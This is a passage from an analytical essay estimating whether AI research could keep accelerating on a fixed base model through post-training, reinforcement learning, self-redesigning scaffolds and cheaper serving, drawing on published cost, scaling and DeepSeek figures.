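That estimate comes mainly from comparing the slopes of two lines in a chart that OpenAI published with o1. The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep as the other. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that better algorithms can make the line steeper. In one set of smaller experiments, an improved method more than doubled the slope. If OpenAI's models improved as much, the entire difference between 100 and 10,000 would disappear, although the experiments used far less compute than o1.

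### How fast AI is getting cheaper to run

Few figures for the falling cost of AI describe a fixed model, though they look even more dramatic. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 13 each year across five benchmarks. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a hard science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. But the later score came from a different model, which its developer had to train.

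The prices in that comparison also reflect cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Tadepalli gives most weight to an estimate that removes the effect of hardware, which is only about 3.2-fold a year. Results also depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.2-fold on another.

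Epoch AI gives the example of a small OpenAI reasoning model that, in April 2025, needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, a newer model needed 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold in eight months. A lab with a fixed base model could achieve some of this saving, because post-training can teach a model to reason more concisely. But getting a smaller model to match an older, larger one also requires training the smaller model.

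*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to measuring the price of one fixed model, using about 21,000 posted prices. It finds that the quality-adjusted price of AI fell by a factor of about 2.1 a year, but that the prices of the same models, followed from month to month, fell by only about 10% a year. The second figure probably understates the improvement in serving software, since a provider whose costs fall can keep its price and take the profit. Still, 10% a year is so far from a factor of 13 that the headline figures must come mostly from new models, better hardware and competition.

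Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because the number of tokens reasoning models used per task grew faster than token prices fell, though buyers were getting better work for their money.

### Post-training in estimates of r

Davidson and Houlden include these gains in their estimate of $r$. They start from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They double that to 2.8 because a lab can use more efficient training to make a smarter model. They then multiply by 1.45 for post-training, which gives about 4.

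A fixed supply of chips for experiments lowers $r$ to 3. Losing the new discoveries that came from ever-larger hardware then lowers it to 1.7, and the growing difficulty of research up to 2030 lowers it further to 1.2.

Without the factor of 1.45, the same reductions would leave a median $r$ of about 0.8, and progress would slow down rather than accelerate. Davidson and Houlden don't derive the factor from data, and they note that post-training might have strongly diminishing returns on a fixed base. Eth and Davidson allow for up to a doubling. They cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training gave gains equivalent to a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as better pretraining algorithms. A factor of 2 would raise the final median to about 1.65. With $p = 0.3$, the pace of progress would then double every eight or nine software doublings, compared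 with 20 at the published median.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate $r$ for efficiency alone, counting only improvements that let the same chips run more copies of an equally capable model. This avoids guessing how many extra copies a smarter model is worth. Better training methods give an $r$ of about 1, and more efficient inference raises it to between 1 and 2. They conclude that efficiency gains alone would probably make progress accelerate.

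That conclusion looks too optimistic, because they don't apply the three reductions to this estimate, which would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6. Making serving cheaper probably depends less on large experiments than improving pretraining does, so the full reduction may be too large, but some of it must apply. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, which is consistent with both a strong acceleration and a clear slowdown.

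### A fast loop and a slow loop

These estimates all combine every kind of software gain into one number. To see what happens between pretraining runs, we have to separate the gains that improve the current model from those that take effect only in the next one.

Let $\varphi$ be the share of each software doubling that takes effect immediately, through post-training, scaffolds or serving. The remaining share takes effect only when a new base model arrives. If $S$ is all the software found so far and $S_b$ is the software the lab had when it began training the current base model, the productivity of the AI workforce and the growth rate of software are

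$$W = S^{\,\varphi}\,S_b^{\,1-\varphi} \qquad\qquad g \propto W^{\,p}\,S^{-\beta}$$

When $\varphi$ is 1, this is the standard growth model with no delay.

Suppose a lab has just automated its research, and software is doubling once a month. The lab trains base models back to back for three months each, using the best pretraining methods known when each run starts. As before, $p$ is 0.3 and $r$ is 2.5. The table shows the pace of progress, in software doublings per month, for three values of $\varphi$.

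| | $\varphi = 0$ | $\varphi = 0.3$ | $\varphi = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Month 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.23 |
| Month 6, before the new base model | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.60 |
| Month 6, after it | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.97 |
| Month 9, before the new base model | 0.90 | 1.25 | 3.11 |
| Month 9, after it | 1.42 | 1.87 | 4.04 |
| Total doublings by month 9 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 14.9 |

The base model that arrives in month 3 brings no improvement, because the lab fixed the methods for training it on the first day. The next one arrives in month 6 and adds the gains from three months of pretraining research all at once.

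In the first column, research slows while the lab waits for a new base model, because the easy ideas run out and the researchers looking for harder ones are no better than before. With $\varphi$ at 0.3, the fast loop makes up for most of this slowdown. Progress speeds up over the nine months, but only in jumps when a new base model arrives. In the last column, the pace also rises between the jumps, which is necessary for progress to accelerate without retraining.

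The dividing line is simple. While the base model stays the same, $S_b$ is constant and the pace is proportional to $S^{\varphi p - \beta}$. It therefore rises only if

$$\varphi > \frac{1}{r}$$

At $r = 2.5$, at least 40% of the gains have to help the current model. At $r = 1.2$, it is 83%.

Davidson and Houlden's factor of 1.45 implies that post-training supplies about 31% of software progress. At that share, progress would accelerate between pretraining runs only if $r$ were above 3.2, and one in twenty of the values in their simulation is that high. If post-training supplies half, as Anthropic's informal estimate suggests, an $r$ of 2 would be enough. So for these gains to be "large" enough to meet Davidson's condition for a very fast takeoff, they must contribute much more than they appear to have in the past.

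A fast loop is still useful even if it is too weak to accelerate on its own. In nine months, the lab in the middle column finds 1.6 more doublings than a lab that has to wait for every improvement, so its software ends up about three times as good as the other lab's.

The share $\varphi$ also depends partly on what the lab chooses to work on. A lab that has just started a long pretraining run could assign most of its AI researchers to post-training until the run is nearly over. This would raise $\varphi$ for a while, unless useful improvements to the old base had already run out. However, the example assumes that a new base model immediately inherits every earlier post-training gain. Prompts, tools and serving code might carry over that easily, but the lab would have to repeat the reinforcement learning, which could add weeks to each cycle.

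### Competing for the same chips

Every way of getting more from a fixed base model, except more efficient serving, uses chips that could be doing other work. Reinforcement learning uses them for a few weeks, while longer reasoning uses them permanently.

The figures for the Claude models give a rough idea of whether that is a good trade. If reasoning training and longer thinking contributed equally to a tenfold gain, each had the same effect as using about 3.2 times the training compute. Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as two software doublings, which would make each contribution equivalent to having ten times as many AI researchers.

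The model with reasoning training wrote two to three times as many tokens per answer, even without extended thinking. On the same chips, a lab could run only a third to a half as many AI researchers, but each would be worth ten of the old ones, so the lab would still get much more research done. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by a further 10 to 20. That would leave the lab with a tenth to a twentieth as many researchers, each worth ten, so it would get no more research done than before.

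This arithmetic assumes that enough weaker researchers can always replace a better one, an assumption Tadepalli rejects for AI research as a whole. In the standard growth model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If there are problems that no number of copies answering quickly could solve, extended thinking is worth the extra compute for those problems. A sensible lab would probably have its AI researchers use extended thinking to choose experiments and interpret surprising results, but not to write routine code.

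More efficient serving eases the competition for chips and can also shorten the wait for the next base model. Suppose a lab uses half of its chips to run AI researchers and half for pretraining. If engineers double the efficiency of serving, the same researchers can run on a quarter of the lab's chips. Moving the freed quarter to pretraining gives it 50% more chips. A three-month run would then take two months, if the work spreads well across the chips.

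## Whether a fixed base model can sustain acceleration

A lab that doubles the productivity of its AI researchers without a new base model has made a one-off gain. For progress to keep accelerating, the improved researchers must find each further doubling sooner than the last.

The condition $\varphi > 1/r$ from the previous section assumes that $\varphi$, the share of gains available to the current model, stays constant. If a base model can be improved only up to a limit, $\varphi$ falls as the lab uses up the improvements, and a loop that accelerates at first will stall before the next base model arrives.

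### A scaffold that redesigns itself

Ord considers a fixed agent in a scaffold that makes it redesign that scaffold repeatedly. Each round could take seconds, so this loop comes closer than any other in AI research to meeting the singularity theorem's condition on generation time. But it probably fails the condition that the gains add up without limit. Ord expects some improvement and then saturation, because the unchanging model limits both the redesigns the agent can think of and how well the agent can use them.

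This is a judgement rather than a proof, and it leaves open how large the gains would be before they ran out. Davidson and Houlden also caution about diminishing returns on a fixed base, but their simulation for Forethought doesn't show the size of those gains because it doesn't separate post-training from pretraining.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment of this kind. It started with one simple coding agent, with tools for running commands and editing files, and kept the underlying language model fixed throughout. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

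After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements included better editing tools and ways of managing long texts.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and that version did worse. Improved agents were therefore better at making further improvements, which an accelerating loop needs. But the loop still won't accelerate if the difficulty of further improvements grows faster than the agents' ability, and 80 rounds from a deliberately simple starting point can't rule that out. Some of the gain probably came from rediscovering features that human engineers had already built into other agents. The agents also couldn't change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

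Two later systems make the self-improvement loop more efficient, but neither is evidence that successive gains come faster on the same model. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This is more relevant to acceleration than the agent's own performance, since a good programmer isn't necessarily good at producing better programmers. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, so it doesn't need a separate search beforehand.

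### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so Ord's scaffold argument doesn't apply to it directly. But it might only make a model more reliable at what its base could already do occasionally. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability $q$ of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

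$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

A base model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Training that raises the success rate per attempt, $q$, to 60% makes the model far more useful but adds little to pass@256.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-learning-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, across several model families. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

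Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest questions the models could solve in one set of maths problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

Greater reliability can still help research a lot. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any of them fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of such projects, while one that gets each right 98% of the time completes 67%. But going from there to perfect reliability would multiply the completion rate by only 1.5. If reinforcement learning could only improve reliability, it would bring one large gain and then little more.

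Later experiments suggest that it can do somewhat more. Yue and colleagues had proposed longer training as a possible way past the base model's limits, and researchers at Nvidia reported that it widened the range of problems a model could solve. But their 1.5-billion-weight model stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued its training in two ways, with 16 or 512 attempts at each problem.

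| Training after the first 3,000 steps | Extra hours on 64 chips | Maths | Programming | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The training method therefore partly caused the plateau, but a week of the better method added only one to two points.

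Two papers from June 2026 trace the problem to the choice of training examples. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a substantial number of problems the base model had failed to solve became solvable during training. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, but pass@256 could fall when the training problems were ones the model already solved often. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains in pass@256 from choosing problems to suit the limits of the model's ability.

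Work that involves several steps and tools may leave more room for improvement. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), reinforcement learning widened the range of problems an agent could solve on tasks that required a sequence of dependent searches, but not on tasks that required only reasoning. AI research looks more like the search tasks, but the experiment used one small model and only 200 training problems.

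In the most detailed comparison, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models with 12 and 14 billion weights on 48,000 maths problems. Usually, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose while the share solved in 1,024 attempts fell. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the larger model rarely solved, both shares rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

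They also compared the strategies behind 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.7 on average, down from 3.2), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16. The base model may still use those strategies, but less often. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing only how likely existing strategies are can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves in a given number of attempts.

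So reinforcement learning can extend what a model does in practice, especially on tasks where the base model's success rate is low but not zero. For a software intelligence explosion, whether these gains continue matters more than whether they count as new abilities.

### Training curves that level off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how performance rises with training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of unseen maths problems that a model solves:

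$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used for reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run closely predicted the second half.

If $B$ is 1 and a lab gets half of the maximum gain in 10 days, it needs 90 days on the same chips to get 90% of it and 990 days to get 99%. Faster research that made training ten times more efficient would cut the 90 days to nine, but it would not raise the maximum gain.

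Some improvements do raise the ceiling. Using higher numerical precision in one part of the model raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and the loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise) also made a large difference. Most of the other choices that Khatri and colleagues tested mainly affected efficiency. Changing the base model improved both the ceiling and efficiency. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that a larger model in the same study matched and then passed the smaller one's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

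The fitted ceilings are less certain than they look, because every S-shaped curve has a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. By step 350, the model trained only on maths had stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the one trained on maths and programming had levelled off.

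But even steady gains per tenfold increase would be a problem for a lab with a fixed stock of chips. If one week of training brings a certain score, the next equal increase arrives in week 10 and the one after that in week 100. To keep gaining points at a constant rate, AI researchers would have to make reinforcement learning ten times as efficient for each increase, in the same amount of time. To speed up, they would have to do it in less and less time. (Points on a test aren't a measure of research ability, and the last few may be worth more than the first, as in the 20-step project.)

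The same training would achieve more with a better base model. Shen, Li and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), using chess because they could repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the better it played after reinforcement learning. With more pretraining, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning also brought a larger gain.

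Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with a billion weights trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Pretraining isn't always the better use of chips, since the best share of compute for reinforcement learning in their 20-million-weight chess model grew from 5% to 32% as the total budget rose. But a lab that keeps an old base model for too long gives up the faster improvement that a new one would allow.

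### Practice material and old knowledge

Reinforcement learning also needs suitable training tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept AI progress on pace in 2025, when high-quality internet text was running short, but that generalisation from this training is still "fairly limited". If that continues, a lab may need separate training tasks for most parts of AI research, including those where results can't be checked quickly.

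Building those tasks is slow today. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for frontier developers, as saying that a shortage of human experts severely limits how fast they can be made. During an SIE, AI researchers could build many of the environments themselves, and Forethought expects a shortage of data to slow the explosion rather than stop it.

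According to the same analysis, if AI researchers invent new methods, programming languages or ways of organising research, their own old base model will have seen none of these in pretraining. Today's models understand standard techniques because their pretraining data contains huge numbers of tutorials, discussions and programs that use them. The AI researchers can read a description of a new method, but current models learn much less from a few documents than from a large and varied collection.

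The faster research moves, the sooner an unchanged base model's knowledge of the lab's own work goes out of date. The lab could reduce this problem by generating many examples of each new method and continuing the model's training on them, but that takes time and chips. A new base model would need similar examples.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek provides the clearest public record of gains from a fixed base model. It used reinforcement learning on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, to produce R1-Zero in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that this training raised the model's score on a difficult school maths competition from 15.6% to 71%. According to Khatri and colleagues, it took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

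R1, a more polished model released alongside R1-Zero, and its May 2025 update also used the V3 base. DeepSeek reported that the update raised R1's score on a later edition of the competition from 70% to 87.5%, while the average answer grew from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens. Part of that gain therefore came from using more computation for each answer.

DeepSeek released V3.2 a year after V3 and still built it on the V3 network. The base wasn't strictly fixed, because engineers had replaced the attention mechanism and continued pretraining. DeepSeek reported that post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. It also reported that V3.2 had less world knowledge than leading proprietary models because it had received less training overall, and that it planned to scale up pretraining to close the gap. This is a rare public explanation of why a developer thought post-training was no longer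 enough.

For other developers, the evidence is weaker.

| Models | What is known | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero | Same base; maths score rose from 15.6% to 71% | Developer's report |
| DeepSeek R1 and its May 2025 update | Same base; maths score rose from 70% to 87.5% with longer answers | Developer's statement |
| Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's Composer 2 | Cursor continued pretraining the base before reinforcement learning | Developer's report |
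| OpenAI's models between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | No fully retrained base for more than a year | Press report |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Gain worth about 9 times the pretraining compute, if o1 came from GPT-4o | Outside inference |
| o1 and o3; Grok-3 and Grok-4 | Roughly tenfold or greater increase in compute for reinforcement learning | Research paper; doesn't show whether the base changed |

The record shows that developers could keep releasing better models for about a year without pretraining a completely new one. This isn't evidence that a fixed base model can sustain acceleration, because the developers were also buying more chips, lengthening the models' answers and sometimes continuing pretraining.

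The increases in compute for reinforcement learning would also be hard to repeat in an SIE. Suppose pretraining takes 100 days and reinforcement learning starts at 3.75% of pretraining compute, as it did for DeepSeek, which is just under four days on the same chips. With ten times as much compute, reinforcement learning would take more than five weeks, and with another tenfold increase it would take about a year. Much of the recent progress may have come from raising this share from a very low level, which a developer can do only once.

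### How the delay can move into post-training

Large reinforcement learning runs can themselves take weeks, partly because the model has to finish an attempt before it can learn from the result. The 100,000-chip-hour run that Khatri and colleagues describe had 7,400 training steps, and answers could be up to about 14,000 tokens long. If the model writes 100 tokens a second and each step has to wait for the longest answer, the run takes at least 12 days, however many chips the lab has.

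Labs can reduce this delay by updating the model while it is still generating answers. In Khatri and colleagues' preferred setup, training can run up to eight steps ahead of the answers, which would lower the minimum to about a day and a half. But AI research involves much longer tasks. If each attempt took an hour because the agent had to run an experiment and read the results, 7,400 steps would take at least five and a half weeks, even with that overlap.

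Better training methods might need fewer steps, and faster serving would reduce the time the model spends generating text, but neither would shorten an experiment that has to run for an hour. A lab could train mainly on short tasks, but it would then depend on the skills carrying over to longer ones.

Post-training on a fixed base also has a generation time, probably days to weeks for a large update. Prompts and tools can change much faster, but the evidence that they can keep improving a fixed model is weaker.

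### How long a fixed base could cover

If a base model has room for one more advance as large as the arrival of reasoning models, which brought a tenfold gain, that advance would equal roughly 6.6 software doublings at Davidson and Houlden's conversion rate. Half of the gain from reasoning models came from longer thinking, and excluding that share, a lab with a fixed stock of chips might benefit from only 3.3 doublings.

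If software initially doubles in a month and the usual values of $p = 0.3$ and $r$ between 1.2 and 2.5 apply, those gains would last three to six months. This estimate is generous because it assumes the gains arrive smoothly, take no time to train into the model and don't become unusually hard to find near the end.

The developers' record suggests a shorter period. They kept a base model in use for about a year at roughly today's pace of research. If research were ten times faster, the same amount of progress would take about five weeks. A lab might get more progress than that from the base, since nobody has shown that developers had reached its limit. But faster research alone wouldn't make the lab's reinforcement learning run ten times faster on the same chips.

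Fixed-base gains could plausibly substitute for a new pretraining run for between a few weeks and half a year. They might last through much or all of a three-month run, but probably not a seven-month one. If software doubled every two weeks instead of every month, the available gains would run out in half the time. A burst of progress that fades before the next base model arrives is more likely than acceleration sustained until then.

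A lab could test this by freezing a base model and letting AI researchers improve everything else. After each round, it would record how long the round took and how quickly the system completed a new set of research tasks with the same total compute. If each doubling in speed took less time than the last through several rounds, including new reinforcement learning runs, the case for acceleration on a fixed base would be much stronger. The lab could then apply the same post-training and tools to a newer base model and compare the two systems to see how much progress it lost by delaying retraining.
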